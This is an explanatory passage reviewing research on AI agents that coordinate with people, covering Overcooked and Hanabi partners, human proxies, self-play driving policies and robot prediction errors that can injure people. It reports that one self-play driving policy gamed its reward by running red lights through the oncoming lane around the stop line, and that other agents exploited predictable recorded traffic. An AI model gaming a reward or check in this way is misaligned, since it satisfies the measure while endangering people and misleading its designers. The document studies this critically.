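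The measure counts only objects that change hands, so it misses some kinds of cooperation. Two cooks who use separate pots and keep out of each other's way work well together without handing anything over. A person may also put an onion on a counter just to free their hands, not to offer it to their partner.

The test with the scripted partner is more convincing because the script only put onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE left 89% of these onions unused, and MEP left 76%. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play used none of them and served no soup, although either could have cooked alone. They may have failed because a counter full of onions was unfamiliar to them, as counters full of plates were to the agents in Cramped Room.

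In Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve a soup alone, reward and constructive interdependence were strongly correlated (r = 0.81). Much of this correlation follows from the layout, because each soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side, which makes four handovers for every 20 points. Teams with COLE averaged 56.87 points, or about 2.84 soups, which require 11.4 handovers. The study counted 11.37, so the number of handovers gives almost no information beyond the score in this layout.

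The researchers also tried rewarding agents for cooperation during training:

r = r_task + 0.3 r_teaming,

where r_teaming measures constructive interdependence. Agents trained this way relied on their partners more and earned about the same task reward. These were preliminary experiments without people, so it is unclear whether a person would find the agents more helpful or just receive more onions.

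### When people do the adapting

People can make up for an agent that does not adapt, as they did when they gave way to self-play agents that kept colliding with them. This raises the score even though the agent has not improved.

Suppose a robot always keeps left and a person starts by keeping right. The robot blocks the person at their first meeting, but the person moves left from then on, so the pair succeeds in nine of ten meetings (90%). With strangers it meets only once, the same robot would get past 19% of the time, at the rates in the French corridor experiment. Only the 19% figure measures how well the robot does with people it has never met. Studies in which people play several games with each agent therefore need to report the first game separately.

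The success rate also doesn't measure how often each partner gives way. Two walkers who took turns stepping aside would each do so five times in ten meetings, whereas a person who meets the rigid robot steps aside every time. A researcher could detect this imbalance by counting each partner's detours or measuring how long each one waits.

In the 2021 Hanabi study, this kind of learning is hard to separate from ordinary practice. People scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first (p = .009), and Siu and colleagues think this is because people adapted. But the second set was with a different bot, so people had probably become better at the game itself. Within each set, where they could learn one bot's habits, the increase was not quite significant (p = .061).

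Leaving people to do the adapting is sometimes acceptable. Pedestrians can keep clear of a tram, for example, because the rails show them where it will go. This works less well when the agent's behavior is hard to work out or the person has no time to learn it.

### Whether human proxies behave like people

Human proxies make testing easier, but they can rank agents in the wrong order. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first and COLE joint last with the human model used by Biswas and colleagues, but with people COLE ranked first and HSP third. Rewards were also much lower with people, by a factor of nearly four for HSP. Differences in game length might explain lower rewards for all the agents, but not the change in order. In Forced Coordination, where the layout leaves less choice of strategy, the ranking with the proxy was closer to the ranking with people.

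Dizdarević and colleagues trained their models of Hanabi players for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, the most thorough attempt to build a standard proxy for human players. Researchers register a test in advance and can then play 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies run on the organisers' server, so no one can train an agent against them.

When the organisers tested the proxies on two-player human games, the person's actual move was among the proxy's two most likely moves 82% of the time. When a hint was available, the proxies gave one on 45% to 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. But the prediction test gives the proxy the true history of a human game before every move, so the proxy's errors cannot build up as they would if it were playing the game itself. The hint rates come from games between proxies, so they do not show how a proxy responds to a partner who plays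 strangely.

The recordings also come from an unusual group of players, who all used the H-Group conventions, a large collection of strategies shared by players on one website. They combine these strategies in different ways, but someone who learned the game at home may know none of them. An agent that scores well with the proxies has shown that it can work with this community, but not that it can work with people in general.

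The data may also lack games that went badly. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game when they can no longer get a perfect score. The lowest score among the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released is 13, so none ended with the team losing all its lives. A model trained on such games has little chance to learn what people do after a serious misunderstanding, when an unfamiliar agent most needs to predict them.

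A plain recording is also a limited proxy because it cannot respond to the agent. If the agent picks up a soup that the recorded person was about to take, the recorded character still walks to the empty pot. Cross-play partners do respond, but they are programs, so cross-play tests only whether an agent can work with other programs.

Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate test of their proxies is to have people play with them, and they leave that test for future work. Until then, a proxy is most useful for finding agents that fail and for choosing which agents to test with people.

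### Rare breakdowns

An average score can hide games in which cooperation collapses. In the Hanabi challenge, an Other-Play agent had a median score of 19 with the two-player proxies but a mean of 13.91. If every game had scored either 19 or zero, about 27% would have scored zero. A person who played one game with this agent could judge it a good partner or a very bad one.

Rarer failures hardly affect even the mean. Suppose an agent normally scores 200 points but freezes and scores nothing in one game out of 1,000. Its average falls by 0.2 points. If 60 people each play one game with it, there is about a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) that none of them sees it freeze. In 100,000 games with the public, it would freeze about 100 times.

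*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* therefore borrows unit testing from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs and check that a program handles each one correctly. The researchers put Overcooked agents in situations where the right action is obvious, and checked whether they took it within a time limit. There were three kinds of test:

- Some begin from an unusual situation. For example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
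- Some involve an awkward partner. For example, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, and the agent should get out of the way.
- Some are meant to require memory. For example, the partner has stopped moving, and the agent should notice this and take over its work.

The researchers made several versions of each test because a learned agent may pass or fail depending on irrelevant details, such as which counter an object is on. They added more cases after playing with trained agents and deliberately behaving in ways people rarely do.

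None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-designed planning agent passed 86% of the tests of unusual situations, 95% of those with awkward partners and 75% of the memory tests. Because the planner had almost no memory, many of the memory tests evidently do not require memory. A perfect score would show only that an agent can handle the cases its testers thought of. The results date from 2021 and do not cover most newer training methods.

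The tests still detected differences that were not visible in the average reward. Agents trained from a wider range of starting situations passed more tests but earned less reward on average, so a designer who looked only at the average would have chosen the less robust agents.

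## Whether self-play drivers fit in with human traffic

Drivers who have never met must settle who goes first at a junction, who gives way on a narrow street, and how large a gap a merge needs. Each has a separate destination, so they don't share a reward as the cooks in Overcooked do. But they all want to avoid a collision, which makes driving partly a coordination problem. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving is probably not one of them.

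Some researchers argue that self-play produces careful drivers without human data if the simulation is large, the conditions vary and the reward describes good driving in detail. Others argue that it produces driving that is effective but unlike a human's unless designers tie the policy to human driving data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

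### Self-play at a very large scale

The best evidence for self-play alone comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025). They trained a policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW for 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of human driving. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

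A single neural network controlled all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world, but they did not all drive alike. The reward had nine terms, covering goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward progress, reversing, red lights and time. For each road user, the simulator drew random weights for most of these terms and gave them to the network as an input. Cars with a low weight on collisions drove aggressively, and a few cars would drive against the traffic. When controlling one road user, the network did not receive the weights or destinations of the others. Training therefore resembled practice with many different partners.

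The researchers also made some drivers erratic, so that the policy would learn to drive defensively and stay safe even when others don't cooperate. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at arbitrary moments. This training is a good reason to expect the policy to cope with people, because a private convention is of little use when many of the other drivers may not follow it.

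The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three public driving benchmarks. On nuPlan, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the previous best. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes, and the researchers judged that five of the collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long test inside GIGAFLOW, cars travelled an average of 3 million km between incidents. People in the United States drive about 829,000 km per police-recorded crash.

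The comparison with people is weak evidence of how the policy would do in human traffic. All 50 cars in each world of the long test were copies of the policy, with their reward weights set for caution. The 3 million km were therefore driven in self-play, and self-play agents in Overcooked and Hanabi also did well with their own copies.

The benchmarks did include other kinds of driver, but these were mostly programs too. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars started from recorded positions and then followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for a car's acceleration:

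dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the gap it tries to keep, a its acceleration limit, and δ a constant, usually 4. On an empty road the car speeds up until v = v₀, and it brakes when the gap becomes too small. The car reacts to whatever is in front of it but doesn't negotiate over who goes first.

GIGAFLOW's reward also contains some human knowledge. The policy did not have to discover which side of the road to use, because the maps gave each lane a direction and the reward penalised driving against it. A detailed reward and recordings of human drivers are thus two ways to supply conventions that self-play might not find, though writing the reward takes more of the designer's judgement.

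PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a company article about driverless trucks, also argues that courtesy can emerge without instruction. According to the company, simulated drivers learn to let others merge because this keeps everyone safer. PlusAI then makes the traffic harder, for instance by telling 60% of the drivers to change lanes at the same time. But it also trains its system on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and checks its plans with a separate safety layer. The article gives no road results for self-play, so it shows commercial interest in the method but not how well it works.

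### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether a small amount of human data could replace the detailed reward. Their agents gained 1 point for reaching the destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The roads, starting positions and destinations came from nine-second scenes in a public dataset recorded by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis.

The researchers first cloned a driver from 200 scenes (30 minutes of driving, or 0.04% of the dataset), using only the path of the Waymo car, which an expert drove by hand. They then trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a divergence penalty that kept it close to the clone. The penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the Diplomacy work, so it mainly penalizes the policy for giving low probability to actions that the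 clone is likely to take. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers tested each policy by having it drive a single car through 10,000 new scenes while all the other road users repeated their recorded movements. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. The table also includes SMART, a model trained by imitation.

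| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
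| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 30 hours | 3.3% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 60.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds. Even without human data, self-play had fewer at-fault collisions than SMART did with 30 hours of data, though more than SMART did with the full dataset. Self-play alone is therefore a better starting point than imitation when recordings are scarce.

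However, the 30-minute policy left the road more than twice as often as pure self-play. Collisions that were not its fault also rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, perhaps because it drove more slowly and so spent longer among recorded cars that could not brake for it. As a result, the two policies completed almost the same share of scenes without a failure. Half an hour of human data changed the kind of failure more than the number of failures, and clearly improving the overall success rate took more data.

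*TerraZero* (2026) argues that this kind of penalty ties behaviour to the recordings and stops self-play from exploring beyond them. But the results suggest that the penalty constrains the policy only loosely. The clone trained on 30 minutes of driving completed only 37% of the scenes without a failure, while the policy that the penalty kept close to that clone completed 97%.

Variety in the training scenes mattered even more than the penalty. When Cornelisse and colleagues increased the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000 while keeping the 30-minute clone, at-fault collisions fell from 14% to 0.7%. This fits the evidence from Overcooked that poor state coverage causes many failures. Even the pure self-play agents received some human data indirectly, because the starting positions and destinations in the scenes came from real traffic.

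Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky had already published self-play drivers with a human penalty in 2024, but their simulator was so slow that 140 million steps in 200 scenes took five days. The 2026 study used over 140 times as many steps, which made it possible to compare different amounts of human data.

### How severe the collisions were

A collision rate counts a light bump in a car park and a crash at speed equally. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also measured severity by the change in the agent's velocity at impact, which predicts how likely a car's occupants are to be hurt:

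Δv = [m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)] (1 + e) u.

Here m₁ is the mass of the agent's vehicle, m₂ is the mass of whatever it hits, u is their closing speed, and e = 0.1 allows for a slight bounce. If two cars of equal mass collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each car's velocity changes by ½ × 1.1 × 10 = 5.5 m/s, or about 12 mph.

| Policy | At-fault collisions | Average Δv | Largest Δv | Share above 15 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
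| Self-play | 213 | 2.10 m/s | 14.80 m/s | 23.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 62 | 1.78 m/s | 7.36 m/s | 2.0% |

The risk of serious injury rises substantially above 15 mph. The 2.0% represents about one collision, so it is uncertain, but pure self-play had dozens of collisions above that speed in the same 10,000 scenes. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in a few scenes.

The measure can badly understate the severity of collisions with pedestrians. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s. By the same formula, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 10.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. The study recorded the agent's change in velocity, so a collision that could kill a pedestrian would look like a light bump. A severity measure for mixed traffic should use the larger of the two changes or report both.

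### Why pure self-play hurries

The pure self-play policy finished its scenes in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while the policy with the penalty took 64 steps. Videos show the pure self-play policy driving fast, cutting in and passing through narrow gaps. The policy with the penalty kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions.

The haste follows from discounting. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the point for reaching the destination is worth 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53 after 64. Suppose the slow trip is perfectly safe, while the fast one ends in a crash with probability p, which costs a point instead of earning one. The fast trip is still better when

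0.68(1 − 2p) > 0.53,

which holds for any p below about 11%. No sensible driver would accept that risk to save less than three seconds, but nothing in the reward rules it out.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with the same problem differently. They limited red lights in training to at most ten seconds, so that cars with a high penalty for running a light never gained by doing so. They also used a discount factor closer to 1 and penalised harsh acceleration.

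Much of the pure policy's strange driving therefore seems to come from excessive speed rather than a private convention. On average, it was 13.3 metres from the human driver's position along the road but only 2.4 metres to the side. A policy with a different convention, such as keeping to the other side of the road, would have shown a large sideways error. The penalty cut the average errors to 5.6 metres along the road and 1.3 metres to the side.

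The study also does not settle the main dispute, because its pure self-play agents had the simplest possible reward and it did not include a policy trained with GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms and erratic drivers. The results show that a little human data can partly replace a detailed reward, but they do not show that a detailed reward fails.

### Recorded cars and cars that react

Recorded cars, like recorded cooks, cannot respond to the agent. They can hit it from behind, and their drivers never give way to it or lose patience with it. An agent that cuts in may avoid a collision because the recorded driver happened to leave a gap, even if a driver who could react would have closed it.

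Agents can also learn to exploit such predictable traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly with the recordings, the agents had an at-fault rate of 0.2% to 0.3% with recorded traffic, lower than any self-play policy. But copies of those agents collided more often when driving together than policies trained by self-play with the penalty, so the agent with the lowest at-fault rate in recorded traffic is not necessarily the best driver.

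The researchers then picked the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran each policy ten times in each scene. They used recorded cars first, then cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives the at-fault collision rates.

| Policy | With recorded cars | With reactive rule-based cars |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Self-play with penalty, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
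| Self-play with penalty, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play with penalty, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7% | Not reported |

The penalty roughly halved at-fault collisions with recorded cars. With reactive cars the advantage was smaller, and for the 3-hour policy it almost disappeared. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In a comparison with fewer training scenes, when tested with reactive cars, the 30-minute policy did slightly worse than pure self-play, at 3.5% against 3.2%. Part of the benefit in the main test may therefore come from coping better with cars that don't respond.

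Rule-based cars can also make an aggressive driver look better than it is, because they brake for anyone who pushes in. A person might brake in time, but might also brake too late, swerve or refuse to give way. Neither kind of traffic shows which of these a person would do.

### Which traffic rules emerge

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia asked which traffic rules a policy learns when its reward does not include them. They followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, because they hope to use the policy in a real car there. They then built test scenes on the same map and judged the results by eye.

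Some lawful behaviour emerged. The car changed lanes before turning in 127 of the 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane for a turn. However, it often moved over only one to three seconds before a left turn.

Self-play did not teach the policy to follow priority rules at junctions. In 63 scenes, two copies of the policy approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the line, the outcome changed in only one scene, so the two copies evidently used some other cue to decide which went first.

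This is the corridor problem at a road junction, since copies of the policy have no reason to prefer the legal rule to one of their own. A person on the main road expects the other car to wait. If the policy follows its private cue and goes, the two may collide, or both may brake and then hesitate. Sisask and colleagues saw a similar stand-off in another simulator, where their policy tried to pass a car while a third was approaching. Both stopped, and neither did anything to resolve it.

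The policy's behaviour at crosswalks was inconsistent too. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of scenes, drove behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. Driving behind a pedestrian avoids a collision if they keep walking at the same speed, as the simulated pedestrians did, but a real one might stop or turn back.

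The policy sometimes ran red lights without penalty by steering the car into the oncoming lane and round the stop line, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line in the car's own lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the rest arose because the test simulator defined a violation differently.

These policies were much weaker than GIGAFLOW's. They had about a tenth as many parameters and scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of standard routes, where GIGAFLOW's scored 93. More training would probably reduce the collisions, but it would not give the policy an incentive to respect a line that has no effect on its reward. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding rewards for some rules. They have no general way to compute whether a car has given way correctly, so for that rule they suggest learning from human data, as Cornelisse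 and colleagues do.

### Scores for human-like driving

Studies often use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to measure how humanlike a driving policy is. The challenge compares simulated traffic with recordings on features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and position on the road, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, 30 minutes of human data raised this score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further.

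*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger human model for the penalty, trained on the full Waymo dataset. The human model could see the whole scene, while each self-play driver saw only its surroundings. The table gives the average test scores.

| Method | Realism score, vehicles | Realism score, pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.710 | 0.648 |
| Self-play with a simple clone, as in 2024 | 0.716 | 0.668 |
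| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Best imitation model tested | 0.766 | Not reported |

The quality of the human model mattered less than one might expect. When Chang and colleagues replaced it with a small one that scored only 0.636 on its own, the self-play policy still reached 0.732. This agrees with the finding that 30 minutes of data are enough for a useful penalty. Rewarding agents for each action that the human model considered likely did not help by itself, probably because most situations allow several reasonable actions and this reward favours only the most common one.

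A high realism score does not guarantee safe driving. SMART scored 0.755 in Cornelisse and colleagues' tests but collided more often than the self-play policy with the penalty. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their agent continued straight on. The agent scored lower for this, although both choices were legal. An agent can also score higher by repeating a recorded collision that exists only because of sensor noise.

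The lower part of the scale is misleading as well. GIGAFLOW's policy scored 0.62 on an earlier version of the metric, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present as evidence of realistic driving without human data. In their results, a policy that never moved any vehicle scored 0.50 and the human recordings scored 0.72, so GIGAFLOW's score was only slightly closer to the human score than to the stationary one.

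### Moving to a city with different conventions

A model trained on human driving can learn the wrong convention if the data come from a place with different traffic rules. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate drivers from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it in a simulation of Boston. In one scene, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on.

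Their method, NOMAD, starts with the clone from the old city and trains it by self-play on the new city's map, with a penalty for moving away from the clone. The map gives the direction of each lane, and the simulator uses local speed limits and traffic density. In a transfer from Boston to Singapore, NOMAD raised the success rate from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the stage of training, and raised realism from 0.68 to about 0.76. Self-play from scratch on the Singapore map succeeded almost every time but was less realistic, mainly in its speed and acceleration.

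Most of the gain came from better handling of the roads. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of episodes to 0.9%, while collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The same policy controlled all the moving vehicles in these tests, so the collision figures do not measure how well it would fit in with Singapore's drivers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map.

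The result still helps to separate written conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, from unwritten habits, such as how small a gap drivers will accept. A map can supply the written conventions, but the habits have to come from local people or from adaptation on the road.

### What would settle the dispute

A fair comparison would train policies on a simple reward and a detailed one, each with and without the human penalty, using the same maps and number of steps. If the penalty improves only the policy with the simple reward, a detailed reward can replace human data. If it also improves the policy with the detailed reward, the recordings contain something that the designers left out of that reward.

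The other drivers in the test should be people who can react. Several people could drive together in a linked simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, without knowing which cars are driven by programs. The scenes should include merges, narrow streets and junctions where either car could go first. Researchers would need to report first encounters separately, as in the kitchen games, and record how often people braked hard or waited.

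Such a study would be large but feasible. If the true at-fault rates were 2.1% and 0.7%, as with the recorded cars, researchers would need about 1,100 encounters with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If each person had 40 encounters, this would take about 28 people per policy, or somewhat more because encounters with the same person are not independent.

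As a cheaper intermediate step, Chang and colleagues propose testing other driving systems in traffic made up of human-like self-play agents. They found that the systems' scores in recorded traffic agreed less with their scores in this traffic than with their scores in traffic generated by an imitation model. They take this as a sign that their agents react more realistically. But unrealistic agents could also lower the agreement, so the method needs to be checked with real drivers.

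Road tests would add problems that these simulations leave out. The policies of Cornelisse and colleagues and of the Tartu group receive accurate lists of nearby objects, whereas a real car has to detect objects with its sensors and may miss some behind a wall or a parked van. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) partly addresses this by training self-play drivers on simulated camera images. Sisask and colleagues plan to put a policy on the road, but they consider their collision rates too high for real traffic and want to train with hidden objects and detection errors before that.

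## How a wrong model of a person can lead to injury

A cook in Overcooked loses a few points after a wrong prediction, but one made on a road or in a hospital corridor can injure someone. An injury happens only if the error changes what the machine or the person does and leaves too little time or space to correct it.

### From a wrong prediction to harm

The machine may overestimate how likely a person is to give way. For example, a hospital delivery robot learns to keep its speed at a corridor crossing because staff nearly always stop to let it through. A visitor who has never seen the robot then approaches the crossing while reading a message on their phone, and doesn't stop. If the robot moves at 1.5 m/s and needs a metre to stop, it has to start braking about two thirds of a second before it would reach the crossing. At that point the visitor may still look as if they are about to stop.

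A machine and a person may also break a tie in the same way. A driverless car and a cyclist meet on a street that parked cars have narrowed to a single lane, and each can either go or wait. If both go, they may collide in the gap. If both wait, they face the same choice again a moment later. Let each of them go with probability r at every attempt. The chance that the waiting ends with both going at once is

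r² / [r² + 2r(1 − r)] = r / (2 − r).

Suppose two agents in a stand-off each move with probability r on every attempt, independently of each other, and collide if both move at once. With r = ½, the stand-off ends in a collision one third of the time and lasts 1.3 attempts on average. If both are more cautious, with r = 0.1, the chance of a collision falls to about 5%, but the average stand-off lasts 5.3 attempts.

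Sometimes the person misreads the machine. Suppose a driverless car slows down near a crosswalk because it is about to drop off a passenger just beyond it. A pedestrian thinks the car is letting them cross and steps out, while the car's software predicts that they will wait. The car's movement is not legible, because slowing down is consistent with both yielding and preparing to drop someone off.

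Finally, the machine may respond to an uncertain prediction by stopping where stopping is dangerous. Suppose a car on a freeway brakes hard from 30 m/s because its software can't predict whether a person on the shoulder will step out. A driver following 30 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, travels 45 metres before braking. If the driver can brake no harder than the car in front, the two cars will collide.

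### Estimating how far to trust a prediction

One remedy for overconfidence is for the robot to keep checking how well its model fits the person in front of it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model in which a person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value):

P(u | x; β) = exp[β Q(x, u)] / Σ exp[β Q(x, u′)], summed over all actions u′.

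Here x is the person's position, u is an action such as a step in some direction, and Q(x, u) measures how well that action serves the goal the robot's model assigns to the person. The modeled person almost always takes the best action when β is large and moves at random when β is zero.

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues treat it instead as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a person who leaves the predicted path may have a good reason that the robot can't see, such as coffee on the floor. After each of the person's actions, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible values of β, as an ad hoc agent does for its partner types.

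A person walking towards a door can either go straight on or swerve, and the value of going straight is 2 higher than the value of swerving. The probability of going straight is 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), which is 0.998 for β = 3 and 0.73 for β = 0.5. A robot that assigns a probability of 90% to β = 3 and 10% to β = 0.5 predicts that the person will go straight with probability 0.97.

Then the person swerves. This had a probability of about 0.0025 under β = 3 and 0.27 under β = 0.5, so the probability of β = 3 falls to

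0.9 × 0.0025 / (0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.27) ≈ 0.08.

For the next step, the robot predicts that the person will go straight with probability 0.08 × 0.998 + 0.92 × 0.73 ≈ 0.75. One surprise has raised the predicted chance of a swerve from 3% to 25%. A robot with β fixed at 3 would still predict a swerve with a probability of about 0.2%, however many times the person swerved.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method with 48 walks they recorded from 16 people. They replayed the walks while a simulated four-rotor drone flew to its own goal. The drone accepted only plans with an estimated collision probability of at most 1%. One version updated the probabilities of about ten possible values of β, while two others kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

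When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. The adaptive version also reached its goal sooner. In a third set of walks, people went to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

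The method can't protect a person whose first unexpected step is the dangerous one. In the example, eight more straight steps would raise the probability of β = 3 to 99% and lower the predicted chance of a swerve to 0.5%, which is below the 1% limit. The robot might then enter the space beside the person just before they swerve. Fisac and colleagues reduce this risk by giving old observations less weight, which keeps the probability of β = 3 from rising too high.

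Their safety estimate also tends to understate the risk, as they acknowledge, because it approximates the collision risk of a whole path by the risk at its most dangerous moment. If a path had ten moments with independent risks of 0.9% each, the total risk would be nearly 9%, but the robot would treat it as 0.9%. The error should usually be smaller, because real risks along a path overlap and the robot keeps replanning.

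Later work has mostly made the method faster and extended it to more people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) explains that robots in earlier real-world demonstrations had to move slowly because computing predictions took so long, and that those demonstrations involved at most two people. Its method simulates many walkers, each with a goal and a value of β drawn from the robot's current estimates. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once and counts where they end up.

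This is 300 times faster than a comparable method on an ordinary processor and gives 125 predictions per second, so someone walking at 1 m/s moves 8 millimetres between predictions. Lu and colleagues also showed a real robot moving safely among several people with different goals. But the designer still has to list the places people might be going, and the model leaves out how people react to the robot.

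### The freezing robot

A robot that allows for a wider range of human movements has less room to move. Suppose it rejects any path with a collision risk above 1%, and each person nearby has a 0.3% chance of stepping in its way. It goes ahead with three people nearby, because the total risk is about 0.9%. A fourth person raises the risk to about 1.2% and the robot stops, so in a busy station it might never start again.

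In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They argue that uncertainty in the predictions contributes little to the problem, so better forecasts of each person's path would not solve it.

A robot moving down a corridor might meet three people walking towards it side by side. Even if it perfectly predicted the paths they would take without its influence, it would find no gap. People usually make room for someone coming towards them, but the robot freezes because its model represents them as moving obstacles that never react.

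The proposed solution is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming that all of them will help avoid a collision. Trautman, Ma and colleagues built such a model in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* and used 488 test runs in dense crowds to argue for this cooperative approach.

Driverless cars face a similar choice between waiting and going ahead. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. This keeps traffic moving, but it puts the car in the path of oncoming drivers, whose behaviour it has to predict.

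### Counting on people to react

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, go further and let a car plan to change what people do. They object that cars that merely predict other drivers and keep out of their way are defensive and hard to read. In their method, the car assumes that a driver will respond to its plan a with whatever action h is best for the driver:

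h*(a) = argmax R_driver(x, a, h), taken over all actions h.

It then chooses the plan that maximises its own reward R_car(x, a, h*(a)), given that response.

A car that treats another driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while Sadigh and colleagues' car merges in front because it predicts that the driver will brake. Their car also learned to block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and to back up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. Nobody programmed these behaviors, and a study with people suggested that they worked.

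The plan is safe only if the prediction about the driver is right. Suppose the car merges 10 metres in front of a driver who is going 5 m/s faster. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s² matches the car's speed with 2.5 metres left between them. A driver who looks away for two seconds hits the car at a relative speed of 5 m/s. If the car had merged behind the driver, the same lapse of attention would have done no harm.

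The data used to train the driver model adds to the risk. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes how researchers learn the driver's reward function from people in a driving simulator. Those people expect to have to react and can't get hurt, so they may brake more reliably than tired or distracted drivers on a real road.

A car can gather evidence before it commits itself. The same group also proposed a reward for actions that reveal a driver's state of mind:

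r = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ r_goal.

Here b is the set of probabilities the car assigns to the driver's possible states, H is the entropy of b, and λ sets the weight of the car's ordinary goal. The car gets a higher reward when an action makes it less uncertain about the driver's state. For example, it might edge towards the lane and merge only if the driver slows down.

### Crashes and recalls

The recall reports that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, show whether errors like these occur on real roads. Each report gives the manufacturer's account of what went wrong.

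The clearest case is a crash involving a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco on June 3, 2022. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes how the Cruise car was turning left while an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other driver went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. Gizmodo reported two injuries.

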